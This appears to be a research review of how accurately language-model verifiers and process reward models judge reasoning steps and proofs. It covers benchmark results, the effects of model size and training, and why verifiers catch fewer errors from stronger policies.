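Among the PRMs, the 7B model did better than the 72B model at judging steps, but this is weak evidence that a smaller PRM is better. A PRM's results depend on the chosen cut-off, the score below which a step counts as wrong. The 7B model rejected somewhat more of both the correct and the incorrect steps, and a stricter cut-off would have the same effect. The two models' balanced accuracies differ by less than two points, and the 72B model did better at judging whole solutions and finding the first error.

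Even those leads are based on few cases. Pandit and colleagues chose the cut-offs on 100 of the 200 solutions, and their percentages for the two Qwen PRMs are consistent with a test on 100 solutions, 18 of them fully correct. If so, the 72B model's acceptance rate on whole solutions is higher because it accepted ten of the 18 correct solutions, while the other model accepted eight.

The wording of the task can matter as much as the size of the model. Pandit and colleagues either asked the verifier directly for the first error or had it judge every step and took the first one it rejected. When asked directly, gpt-oss-20B had a balanced F1 of 45.3 and gpt-oss-120B had 60.6. Judging every step raised their scores to 57.8 and 64.8, which narrowed the gap from 15.3 points to 7.0. Qwen3-32B scored lowest of the three smaller Qwen3 models when asked directly, but beat the 8B model when they judged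 every step.

Results for the same model also vary between papers. In the direct test, Pandit and colleagues measured 34.3 for Qwen3-8B, while Zhou and colleagues, who adapted Pandit's prompt, measured 29.1. A difference of a few points between neighbouring sizes is therefore weak evidence that one size verifies better than the other.

### How weak verifiers fail

All 23 general-purpose models accepted between 84% and 98% of the correct steps, while their catch rates ranged from 10% to 79%. When Pandit and colleagues ranked these models from best to worst by balanced F1, catch rates fell towards zero and acceptance rates rose slightly towards 100%. The ranking also roughly matched how well the models solve hard problems themselves.

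Llama-3.3-70B accepted almost every step, giving it the highest acceptance rate of all the verifiers. It accepted about 1,063 correct steps and 701 wrong ones, so 60% of the steps it accepted were correct. Since 58% of all steps are correct, its approval carried almost no information. By comparison, 86% of the steps GPT-5 accepted were correct, as were 67% of those Qwen3-8B accepted.

The difference is starker on the first-error task. Llama-3.3-70B located the first error in 2 of the 158 flawed solutions, and GPT-5 in 99.

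Qwen2.5-7B was also too lenient, but its few rejections were no better than chance. It rejected 16% of the correct steps and only 13% of the wrong ones, so a step was slightly more likely to be correct if the model had rejected it than if it had accepted it.

The errors that verifiers miss are often gaps in an argument that looks complete. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about polynomials but proved it for a single input. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step without mentioning the gap. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out, and the same verifier accepted that too.

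Two features of the benchmark make leniency look worse in the step scores. Annotators marked a step as wrong if it was true but insufficiently justified, so a verifier with a looser standard of proof loses points even when it has understood the mathematics. Steps that rest on an earlier mistake also count as wrong, so the flawed solutions contain about five wrong steps each. A verifier that misses the original mistake will probably accept the steps that follow from it, so one oversight can count as five. The first-error scores avoid this repeated counting, but the weakest verifiers do no better on them.

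Hard2Verify did not test the over-strict small models from ProcessBench, such as Llama-3.1-8B, so it doesn't establish that every weak verifier is lenient. Leniency also occurs outside mathematics. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 records of AI agents using tools such as web search, and had people label 8,509 of the agents' steps as correct, neutral or wrong. The 20 models they tested as verifiers leaned markedly towards labelling steps as correct.

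### Over-acceptance of whole proofs

Newer and larger models still accept many flawed proofs. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven model configurations as verifiers on 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level statements. Experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from slips that a small correction would fix. The verifiers judged each proof as a whole, so the results don't measure accuracy on individual steps.

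Kong and colleagues gave each verifier two scores. The simple score required only that it correctly classify the proof as valid or invalid. The stricter score also required its explanation to agree with the experts' account of what was wrong and where. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, compared the explanations with the experts' notes, and people who checked its comparisons agreed with 96.7% of them.

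| Verifier | Acceptance rate | Catch rate | Catch rate with the right reason | Balanced F1 | Balanced F1 with the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8% | 63.1% | 50.3% | 70.9 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 43.0% | 68.9 | 58.5 |
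| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 30.7% | 55.0 | 46.4 |

The acceptance rates in the table are for the simple score and hardly change under the stricter one. Among large open models, gpt-oss-120b accepted about 61% of invalid proofs, and Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, accepted 45%. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the best models at writing proofs in the same study, accepted 62%. Neither size nor general ability therefore guarantees a high catch rate.

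Intern-S2-Preview-35B had the same simple score as gpt-oss-120b with less than a third of the parameters. It may have been at a disadvantage, because the benchmark favours proofs that are difficult for it. Kong and colleagues used this model to select the proofs and kept those on which its repeated verdicts disagreed.

Requiring the verifier to give the right reason for a rejection lowered the catch rate by 12 points on average and the balanced F1 by 9. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with an inadequate explanation. Lucky rejections like these also inflate catch rates on whole solutions. Counting them as correct matters if a policy uses the verifier's comments to repair its proof, because it would then repair the wrong part.

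Stricter verifiers reject valid proofs more often. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, such as when it treated a conventional omission as an error. The 35B Intern model rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones, compared with 112 for GPT-5.5. For both models, more than 80% of the accepted invalid proofs had faulty reasoning or an incomplete structure.

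Kong and colleagues also compared verification with proof writing on 31 doctoral-level problems. Models that wrote better proofs tended to catch more invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean an identical order). But they also tended to reject more valid proofs, so the correlation between proof writing and balanced F1 was only 0.21. These correlations are rough because they come from only eleven configurations, two of which are the same model at different settings.

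### Training against size

The strongest evidence that training can outweigh size comes from comparing versions of the same model. When Zheng and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-Math-7B to find the first error, it scored 19.9 on ProcessBench, while the 72B version scored 45.5. After they trained the 7B model on Lightman and colleagues' human labels, it scored 56.5, so training raised the score more than a tenfold increase in size did.

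The kind of training matters too. Zheng and colleagues tested five PRMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found scores from 26.6 to 56.5. Among general-purpose models on Hard2Verify, Qwen3-8B, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 53.5 on steps, while Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters but did not reason at length, scored 42.8.

Kong and colleagues obtained a similar result with a newer model. They trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, and rewarded it for sound explanations as well as correct verdicts. On 94 proofs held out from training, its balanced F1 rose from 61.5 to 79.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5 at its highest setting. When the trained model checked each proof eight times and accepted only those that passed every time, its score rose to 82.1. But the training data included other proofs of problems from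 the same benchmark suite, so its lead over GPT-5.5 may be smaller on unfamiliar problems.

Within most model families, larger models were much better verifiers on ProcessBench, with a very large gain from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-8B. On Hard2Verify, the gains were small or absent across wide ranges of size in the same families. Models in one family may also differ in training, so even comparisons within a family don't isolate the effect of size.

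### No law for the size ratio

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published scaling law that gives step accuracy as a function of the ratio between the verifier's size and the policy's. Scaling laws are formulas that predict performance from quantities such as size or computation, and researchers have fitted them for many properties of language models. A scaling law for step verification could be used to estimate how large a verifier has to be to check a policy of a given size.

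The closest results don't measure how a verifier's accuracy on reasoning steps changes with its size. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that a reward model's loss on held-out data falls as a power law in its number of parameters, but the formula has no term for the policy's size and doesn't predict accuracy on steps. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied the sizes of both the judge and the policy, but they measured how well the policy learned to write stories.

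*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) more directly addresses weak models supervising strong ones. It models oversight as a contest and predicts the overseer's chance of success from the gap in general capability between the two sides. In this model, skill at a task stays flat while a system is too weak for it, rises with general capability, then levels off once the system has mastered the task. This pattern might explain why accuracy rises steeply with size for Qwen2.5 models on ProcessBench but stays flat on Hard2Verify. However, the paper's four tasks are games such as Mafia and debate, and none involves checking the steps of a solution.

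In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues paired many verifiers with many policies, using whole solutions to problems with known answers. A similar study of individual steps would require human labels for the solutions of every policy, and Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours of work to cover three policies.

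## What happens to a fixed verifier when the policy gets stronger?

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues had 15 models check one another's solutions and found that the same verifier can catch most of a weak policy's errors but miss most of a strong policy's.

### Fifteen models checking one another

The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each served as both policy and verifier, giving 225 pairs, including each model with itself. The 12 benchmarks supplied 4,444 problems, of which 2,347 were in mathematics, 1,196 tested college-level knowledge, and 901 required reasoning about short texts or graduate-level science.

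Zhou and colleagues chose eight of each model's 64 attempts at each problem for the verifiers to judge, four right and four wrong where possible. The verifiers were generative and judged whole solutions. A solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the known one.

A strong policy solves the easy problems and fails mainly on hard ones, so if verifiers miss more of its errors, the cause could be harder problems rather than subtler errors. To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues measured the catch rate only on problems that each of the 15 policies got wrong at least once. For each problem, they randomly picked one wrong solution from each policy, so every policy contributed the same number of errors on the same problems. They repeated this eight times and averaged the results. They measured the acceptance rate the same way, using problems that every policy solved at least once.

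On these matched problems, most pairs had an acceptance rate above 70%, and it rose towards 100% for the strongest policies. The catch rate fell by much more than the acceptance rate rose. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. The catch rate also fell in the other two subject areas, and for nearly every verifier.

Suppose Qwen2.5-72B accepts 95% of correct solutions from both policies. A correct solution by Llama-3.1-8B is then about three times as likely to pass as a wrong one (95% vs. 32%). A correct solution by Qwen3-32B is only 1.14 times as likely to pass as a wrong one (95% vs. 83%), so the verifier's approval is hardly any evidence that the solution is correct.

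The decline occurred with several prompts and kinds of verifier. Zhou and colleagues also found it when they told Qwen2.5-72B to grade step by step, or to solve the problem itself before judging. They found it with Qwen3-235B too, and with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B using extended reasoning, although the catch rates of these last two fell less.

Mistakes in the answer key are unlikely to be the main cause of the fall from 68% to 17%, although they could produce a similar pattern. If the key is wrong, a strong policy's correct solution counts as an error, and a verifier that rightly accepts it appears to have missed one. For such mistakes to explain the whole fall, at least three quarters of Qwen3-32B's supposed errors would have to be correct solutions.

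The small rise in the acceptance rate is easier to explain as an artifact of the study's scoring. Weak policies probably reach the right answer through faulty working more often than strong ones do. A verifier is correct to reject such a solution, but the study counts it as a false rejection.

Pandit and colleagues found a similar pattern for individual steps in Hard2Verify. As verifiers, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught wrong steps most often in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three policies. But the strongest policy's errors weren't the hardest to catch. GPT-5 wrote more solutions that were fully correct, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong steps were caught least often.

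### Fewer surface errors

Zhou and colleagues think that strong policies' errors are harder to catch because fewer of them are obvious. A weak policy often contradicts itself or gets simple arithmetic wrong, while a strong policy is more likely to make one mistake early and then reason consistently from it, which produces a coherent solution with a wrong answer.

The paper illustrates this with a probability problem. Paul and Jesse each choose a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both choose an odd prime (probability 25/36) or both choose 2 (probability 1/36), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

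Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified these cases and noted that one even and one odd number give an odd sum. It then added the probabilities of all the cases, including the odd one, and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction and worked out the correct answer.

GPT-4o made a different mistake on the same problem. It wrote that both numbers must be odd for the sum to be even, missed the case where both are 2, and answered 25/36. The rest of the solution was consistent with this false claim. Qwen2.5-72B repeated the claim in its check and accepted the solution, although it had found the right answer when it checked Llama's solution.

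To test the explanation on a larger scale, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong solutions for surface errors, namely contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers. The better a policy was at solving problems, the fewer of its wrong solutions contained such errors.

This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because strong and weak policies' solutions differ in other ways too. A more direct test would compare catch rates for the same kind of error. If verifiers caught a strong policy's arithmetic slips as often as a weak policy's, the mix of errors would be a good explanation for the decline. If they caught them less often, the polished writing around the slips might be making them harder to detect. GPT-4.1-mini may also have missed more surface errors in polished solutions, which would exaggerate the trend.

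### Errors that pass every check

A verifier may have a low catch rate because it has a moderate chance of missing each error, or because it reliably catches some errors and never catches others. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore treats the chance of a false acceptance as specific to each error rather than constant for the verifier. Errors for which this chance is close to 100% are blind spots.

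The distinction between chance misses and blind spots matters if the verifier checks each solution several times. Suppose it accepts 83% of a policy's errors, as Qwen2.5-72B did with Qwen3-32B. If every error has an 83% chance of passing each check, and the checks are independent, only about 16% of the errors will pass ten checks. But if 83% of the errors are blind spots, which the verifier always accepts, all of those will pass no matter how many times it checks.

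The paper takes Zhou and colleagues' results as evidence that stronger policies' errors fall into the verifier's blind spots more often. That may be right, but the study can't confirm it. Each verifier gave only one verdict per solution, and the same catch rate could result from errors it consistently misses or from errors it misses only some of the time.

In both cases, a verifier's catch rate on one policy's errors may be much higher than on another's. This could be a problem during training, when the policy keeps changing. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, warns that tests on a fixed set of outputs may understate how often a verifier accepts wrong solutions from a policy in training, but says nobody has measured this directly.

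### PRMs trained on another policy

A new policy differs from the old one in more than strength, so a verifier trained on the old policy's solutions may do worse on the new one's simply because they are unfamiliar. This is a distribution shift, a difference between training data and later inputs.

PRMs trained on continuations have an additional problem, because their labels reflect one particular policy's chance of success and another policy may succeed more or less often. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the resulting error in two. Let r be the PRM's score for a partial solution, q₁ the chance that the policy behind the training labels completes it correctly, and q₂ the same chance for the policy now in use. Then

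r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

The first term is the PRM's own error, and the second comes from the change of policy. For example, the old policy might succeed from a certain step 60% of the time and the new one 90%. A PRM score of 0.65 would be 0.05 too high for the old policy but 0.25 too low for the new one. The PRM may then discard a partial solution that the stronger policy would probably complete correctly.

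Qiao and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the new policy is weaker. They trained a PRM on problems with images and compared its scores with how often InternVL2.5-2B, a small model, reached the right answer in 16 continuations. The scores were too high on average, especially on a set of problems that differed from the training data.

The second term exists only because these PRMs predict success. Whether a step is correct doesn't depend on which policy continues from it, so a PRM trained on human labels of step correctness avoids this part of the error. It may still incorrectly score steps written in an unfamiliar way.

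In *PRM-BAS*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined how well a PRM transfers between policies. Their PRM also works on problems with images and predicts eventual success. They trained it on partial solutions by Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then used it to guide the search of those two policies and four others. The table gives the average accuracy of the final answers on four benchmarks.

| Policy | In the PRM's training data? | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the PRM | Gain in points |
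|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-2B | No | 43.4% | 50.9% | 7.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | No | 43.5% | 54.8% | 11.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Yes | 53.8% | 62.4% | 8.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | No | 53.9% | 56.9% | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | No | 54.1% | 60.7% | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes | 62.0% | 66.4% | 4.4 |

The InternVL models gained less from the PRM than Qwen models of about the same ability. The two 2B models scored about the same without the PRM, but the Qwen model gained almost four points more with it. InternVL2-8B gained less than half as much as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, though the PRM had not been trained on outputs from either model. Greater strength can't explain these differences. Hu and colleagues attribute them to the InternVL models' output style, which was absent from the PRM's training data.

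The policy's strength seems to matter as well. Among the Qwen models, the gain fell from 11.3 points for the weakest to 4.4 for the strongest. Stronger policies have fewer errors left to fix, but the gain also shrank as a share of those errors, from 20% to 12%. However, gains measure a verifier's accuracy only indirectly, because they also depend on whether the policy produces any better steps for the PRM to choose.

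Hu and colleagues then trained one PRM only on partial solutions from Qwen2-VL-7B and another only on those from the stronger Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 62.3% when guided by the first PRM and 61.1% when guided by the second. The difference is small, and the second PRM did better on one of the four benchmarks. Qwen2-VL-7B was the only policy in this comparison, so another possible explanation is that its solutions are better training data for any policy.

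### Separating unfamiliarity from strength

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a fuller test in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using olympiad-style mathematics problems. They trained some verifiers on solutions from weak policies, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and others on solutions from strong policies, which solved 42% to 50%. They then tested both kinds of verifier on new solutions from each group of policies, covering all four combinations of training data and policy. Both groups of policies answered the same questions.

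These verifiers compared whole solutions. Each was given a correct and a wrong solution from the same policy and had to choose the correct one. It scored a point only if it chose correctly with the solutions in both orders.

Every verifier trained on weak policies did worse on strong policies' solutions. Verifiers trained on strong policies usually did worse on weak policies' solutions too, but the drop was generally smaller. If policy strength were the only factor, these verifiers should have done better on the weak policies' solutions.

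A simple model separates the two effects. Let u be the points a verifier loses because solutions are unfamiliar, and h the points it loses because strong policies' solutions are harder to judge. A verifier trained on weak policies' solutions loses u + h points when it moves to strong policies' solutions. A verifier trained on strong policies' solutions loses only u − h when it moves to weak ones, because the new solutions are unfamiliar but easier to judge. Singh and colleagues found that both losses were usually positive and that the first was larger. The first loss is larger only if h is above zero, so strong policies' solutions were harder to judge. The second is positive only if u is larger than h, so unfamiliarity usually mattered more.

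This assumes that unfamiliarity hurts a verifier equally whether it is trained on obvious errors and tested on subtle ones or the reverse. But practice on subtle errors could also prepare a verifier for obvious ones, while practice on obvious errors may help little with subtle ones. Some of the apparent extra difficulty of subtle errors would then come from a difference in how well the training transfers.

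Training verifiers on strong policies' solutions rather than weak ones' raised their accuracy on strong policies' solutions by up to 7.6 points. Part of this benefit was probably general, since these verifiers also judged weak policies' solutions about as well as verifiers trained on them.

Unfamiliarity may matter less in Zhou and colleagues' experiment because their verifiers were general-purpose models, not trained to judge a particular group of policies. But the strongest policies included the newer Qwen3 models, whose style may have been less familiar to older verifiers.

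Strong policies' errors may also be hard to catch simply because the wrong solutions are close to correct ones. *Aletheia* (2026), a set of tests for code verifiers, includes one test with code from policies stronger than those in the verifier's training data and a separate test with wrong programs that closely resemble correct ones.

### The gap in ability or the policy's own strength?

If the share of errors a verifier catches depends only on the gap in ability between it and the policy, developers can maintain that share by improving both equally. But if stronger policies make errors that are harder for verifiers of any ability to catch, the share may fall even when the verifier improves as much as the policy.

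Results for a single verifier can't distinguish these possibilities, because every improvement in the policy also changes the gap. A grid of 15 policies and 15 verifiers can, because it includes pairs with similar gaps at different levels of ability. In the simplest model, the catch rate C depends on the verifier's ability v and the policy's ability p:

C = a + bv − cp.

If the catch rate C depends only on the gap between verifier ability v and policy ability p, then b equals c, and C stays the same when v and p rise equally. If c is larger than b, C falls when they rise equally. Zhou and colleagues study the two abilities separately and don't fit such a model, but some of their results help narrow down which case holds.

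A verifier's catch rate can fall as the policy gets stronger, even while the policy is still weaker than the verifier. Qwen3-235B has more than three times as many parameters as the largest open policy in the study and is probably better at mathematics than all the open policies, yet its catch rate also fell as the policies got stronger.

The verifier's ability also seems to matter less when the policy is strong. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers. In mathematics, both caught fewer errors as the policy got stronger, and the difference between them shrank. The simple model above predicts a constant difference, so b can't be the same for every policy. The policy's absolute strength might matter, but the gap between policy and verifier could also explain the result by itself if catch rates level off near a minimum. Both verifiers would then be close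 to that minimum for the strongest policies.

The gap alone can't determine how many errors a verifier catches, because the catch rate also depends on how strict the verifier is. On the reasoning problems outside mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B caught more of the strongest policy's errors than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o is the stronger verifier. Both caught fewer than half. But GPT-4o accepted more of the correct solutions, and its balanced accuracy was still slightly higher, so the gap might still determine how well a verifier distinguishes correct solutions from incorrect ones.

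Comparing how well each model checks its own solutions would test the gap explanation with the gap at zero, but a model may overlook its own errors for the same reasons it made them. Models from the same family may also share blind spots, which could partly explain Qwen2.5-72B's low catch rate on Qwen3-32B. Pairs of similarly able models from different families would give a fairer comparison, but there are few such pairs among 15 models.

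The answer also depends on how one measures ability. Zhou and colleagues use solving ability, a scale on which the gap between 50% and 60% is the same as the gap between 89% and 99%. Measured by the odds of success, the first gap is a factor of 1.5 and the second a factor of 12.

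## Do verifiers fail mainly on steps they could not have produced?

A strong policy can write steps that a weaker verifier would never have thought of, and perhaps could not prove even after reading them. If a verifier fails mostly on such steps, only a more capable verifier will prevent those failures. If it fails mostly on steps within its ability, better prompts or training could help a model of the same size. Studies of whole answers suggest that verifiers fail more often on problems they can't solve, but also misjudge many answers to problems they can solve. There is much less evidence about individual steps.

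### An error rate and a share

The question can mean how much more often a verifier fails on steps it could not have produced, or what share of its failures occur on such steps. The share also depends on how common those steps are, so a verifier can fail much more often on them and still make most of its errors on other steps.

Suppose a verifier misjudges 5% of the steps it could prove and 40% of those it could not. It is then eight times as likely to misjudge a step it could not prove. The table shows how its errors are distributed across 2,000 steps.

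| Steps it could prove | Errors on those steps | Errors on the other steps | Share of errors beyond its ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 (80%) | 80 | 160 | 67% |
| 1,900 (95%) | 95 | 40 | 30% |

With these error rates, steps the verifier cannot prove account for less than half of its errors once it can prove more than eight ninths (89%) of the steps. In ProofGap, where models had to prove single steps from an analysis textbook, the best two models proved 88% and the small specialists 36% to 40%. If the same error rates applied to them, about half of the best two models' errors would be on steps they could not prove, compared with more than 90% of the small specialists' errors.

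Dividing errors by whether the verifier could have produced the step works only for correct steps, because nobody can prove a false one. Yet most failures are on wrong steps. In Hard2Verify, gpt-oss-120B rejected about 59 correct steps and accepted about 299 wrong ones. To catch a wrong step, a verifier has to find a counterexample or a flaw in the argument.

Hard2Verify counts true but poorly justified steps as wrong. Greater ability could even cause a verifier to fail on these steps, because a verifier that can supply the missing argument may not notice that the solution left it out.

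### Judges that can and cannot answer the question

*JudgeBench* (2024), an early comparison, had models judge pairs of solutions and separately try to solve the same problems. Models were about as accurate at judging as at solving, except in coding, where they were more accurate at solving. But similar averages don't show that a model fails at both tasks on the same problems. A model that solves 60% of the problems and judges 60% of the pairs correctly may misjudge many pairs of solutions to problems it solved.

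*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ability to answer questions with their ability to judge answers, question by question. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions about business and finance, and the researchers added 40 on mathematics and reasoning from an older benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers using a reference solution. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then judged the answers, so the researchers knew whether each judge had answered the same question correctly itself.

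The study measures agreement between judges and experts with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If a judge and the experts agree on 80% of the answers, and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.6. The table gives kappa for single answers, which the judge marked correct or incorrect.

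| Judge | Questions it answered correctly | Questions it answered wrongly | Questions it answered wrongly, with a human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered wrongly. Most did much better on questions they had answered correctly, though for Yi the difference is within the margin of error.

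Questions that a judge can't answer may also be harder to judge for other reasons, such as complicated wording or subtler errors in the answers. These are unlikely to be the main cause, because agreement rose sharply between the last two columns, where the questions and answers are the same but the judge was also given a correct solution written by a person. The judges therefore mainly lacked a correct answer to compare with.

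An incorrect reference, by contrast, lowered agreement. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, average agreement across the five judges was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with one that people had altered to make it wrong. A judge's own wrong answer can have the same effect. When judges had to pick the correct answer from a pair, using its own answer as the reference lowered GPT-4o's kappa from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it had answered wrongly and raised it from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly.

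Self-preference may exaggerate the effect. The judges also graded their own answers, and they accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. When a judge got a question wrong, one of the six answers it graded for that question was its own wrong answer.

Krumdick and colleagues don't report what share of a judge's errors fell on questions it had answered wrongly, but their results on pairs allow a rough estimate. GPT-4o's F1 (here the usual combination of precision and recall) was 0.88 on questions it had answered correctly, 0.62 on the others and 0.82 overall. These figures imply that about three quarters of the pairs came from questions it had answered correctly. If the shortfall from a perfect F1 is treated as the error rate, about half of GPT-4o's errors fell on questions it had answered wrongly, compared with about two thirds for Qwen2.5-7B, the weaker judge.

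### Easy, medium and hard problems

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues had 15 models check one another's solutions and found that better solvers were generally better verifiers. The relationship was nearly linear when they averaged over all problems, but its shape changed when they grouped problems by difficulty, measured by the 15 models' average solve rate.

On medium problems, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, balanced accuracy rose steadily with solving ability (correlation above 0.9), but only gradually. In mathematics, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of these problems and had a balanced accuracy of about 75%, compared with about 70% for a model that solved about 50%.

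On hard problems, solved 10% to 30% of the time, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% in mathematics and hardly changed with solving ability in the other two subject areas. On mathematics problems with a success rate between 20% and 30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both verified with about 70% accuracy. If verifiers failed mainly on problems they couldn't solve, one would expect Qwen3-32B to have verified more accurately than Qwen2.5-72B. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reliable verification requires a level of solving ability that none of the models reaches on such problems. That is possible, but without a model above that level, their data can't confirm it.

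On easy problems, solved 80% to 90% of the time, balanced accuracy rose steadily until the verifier solved about 90% of the problems. Beyond that threshold, small improvements in solving came with large improvements in verification. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their balanced accuracies on those problems differed by about 10 points. Inability to solve the problems can't explain that difference. Zhou and colleagues suggest that verifiers also differ in how well they notice subtle mistakes in solutions to problems they can solve.

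### Solving the problem and comparing answers

Difficulty also affected the two kinds of error differently. As problems got easier, verifiers accepted more of the correct solutions, but the catch rate showed no clear trend. (Two Qwen3 models with extended reasoning were exceptions and caught more errors on easier problems.)

According to Zhou and colleagues, the acceptance rate changes because many verifiers solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the policy's. A verifier is more likely to get a hard problem wrong, and it then rejects a correct solution because the answers disagree.

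To test this, the researchers examined GPT-4o's checks of 5,000 sampled correct solutions at each difficulty level. They used GPT-4.1-mini, with access to the correct answers, to determine whether each check included an attempt to solve the problem and whether that attempt contained a mistake. In the hard group, 39.1% of the false rejections contained such a mistake.

This directly estimates a share of failures, but only among false rejections of whole solutions. It doesn't show exactly how many of those rejections involved problems that GPT-4o couldn't solve. GPT-4o may have made a mistake during a check on a problem it usually solves, and the mistake may not have caused the rejection. It may also have been unable to solve some of the problems it didn't try to solve while checking. Still, about three fifths of the false rejections contain no solving mistakes.

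A simple model shows what would happen if verifiers did nothing except solve and compare. Let s be the chance that the verifier solves the problem, and m the chance that its wrong answer matches the policy's wrong answer. Then

- acceptance rate = s
- catch rate = 1 − (1 − s)m

If s is 30% and m is 10%, the verifier accepts only 30% of correct solutions but rejects 93% of wrong ones. Even when its own answer is wrong, it rejects most wrong solutions because their answers rarely match its own.

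When a question has only a few possible answers, the verifier's and the policy's wrong answers coincide more often. On a question with three options, a verifier that always chooses a wrong one accepts no correct solutions. Its choice matches the policy's wrong answer half the time, so it accepts half of the wrong solutions and catches the other half. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 25%, well below the 50% it would get by guessing. Zhou and colleagues say this is why verifiers did worse than chance on hard problems in their reasoning tests, some of which have three options.

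So a verifier that solves the problem itself and compares its solution with the policy's becomes too strict when problems exceed its ability. But the weak verifiers in Hard2Verify were far too lenient, so the errors they missed need another explanation. One possibility is that the verifier follows the policy's reasoning instead of working independently. Qwen2.5-72B did this in the example with two random primes. It repeated GPT-4o's false claim, although it had solved the same problem while checking Llama's solution.

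Comparing answers is even less useful for checking proofs, because the problem already states the conclusion. A verifier can agree with that conclusion and still overlook a gap in the argument.

### Failures on problems the judge can solve

*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models misjudge pairs of answers to problems they can solve. This solve-to-judge gap, P(j = 0 | s = 1), is the probability of a wrong judgement given a correct solution. It ranged from 14.9% to 35.2% across several widely used models, compared with 50% for picking an answer at random.

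The gap varied with the subject as well as the model. Two models with 7 billion parameters had these error rates on problems they had solved:

| Judge | College-level knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.7% | 33.7% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28.1% | 15.3% | 47.2% |

The science figures probably overstate how often the models misjudge answers to problems they can solve. GPQA questions have four options, so a model guessing at random is right a quarter of the time. A lucky guess counts as a solved problem but doesn't help the model judge someone else's answer. Guessing can't explain the result for MATH, where Qwen2.5-7B misjudged a third of the pairs.

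In this study, models that solved more problems were still better judges. Including the correct answer in the prompt raised accuracy to around 95% for all of them, so knowing the answer prevents most errors. But a model that can work out the answer on its own doesn't always do so when judging. Sun and colleagues found that models solve problems less well while judging than when solving is the whole task.

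The remedy was to train Qwen2.5-7B to write its own solution before comparing the two answers. Half of the reward was for a good solution and half for the correct verdict. This reduced the gap more than twice as much as training that rewarded only the verdict, so at least some of the failures happened because the model did not use an ability it had.

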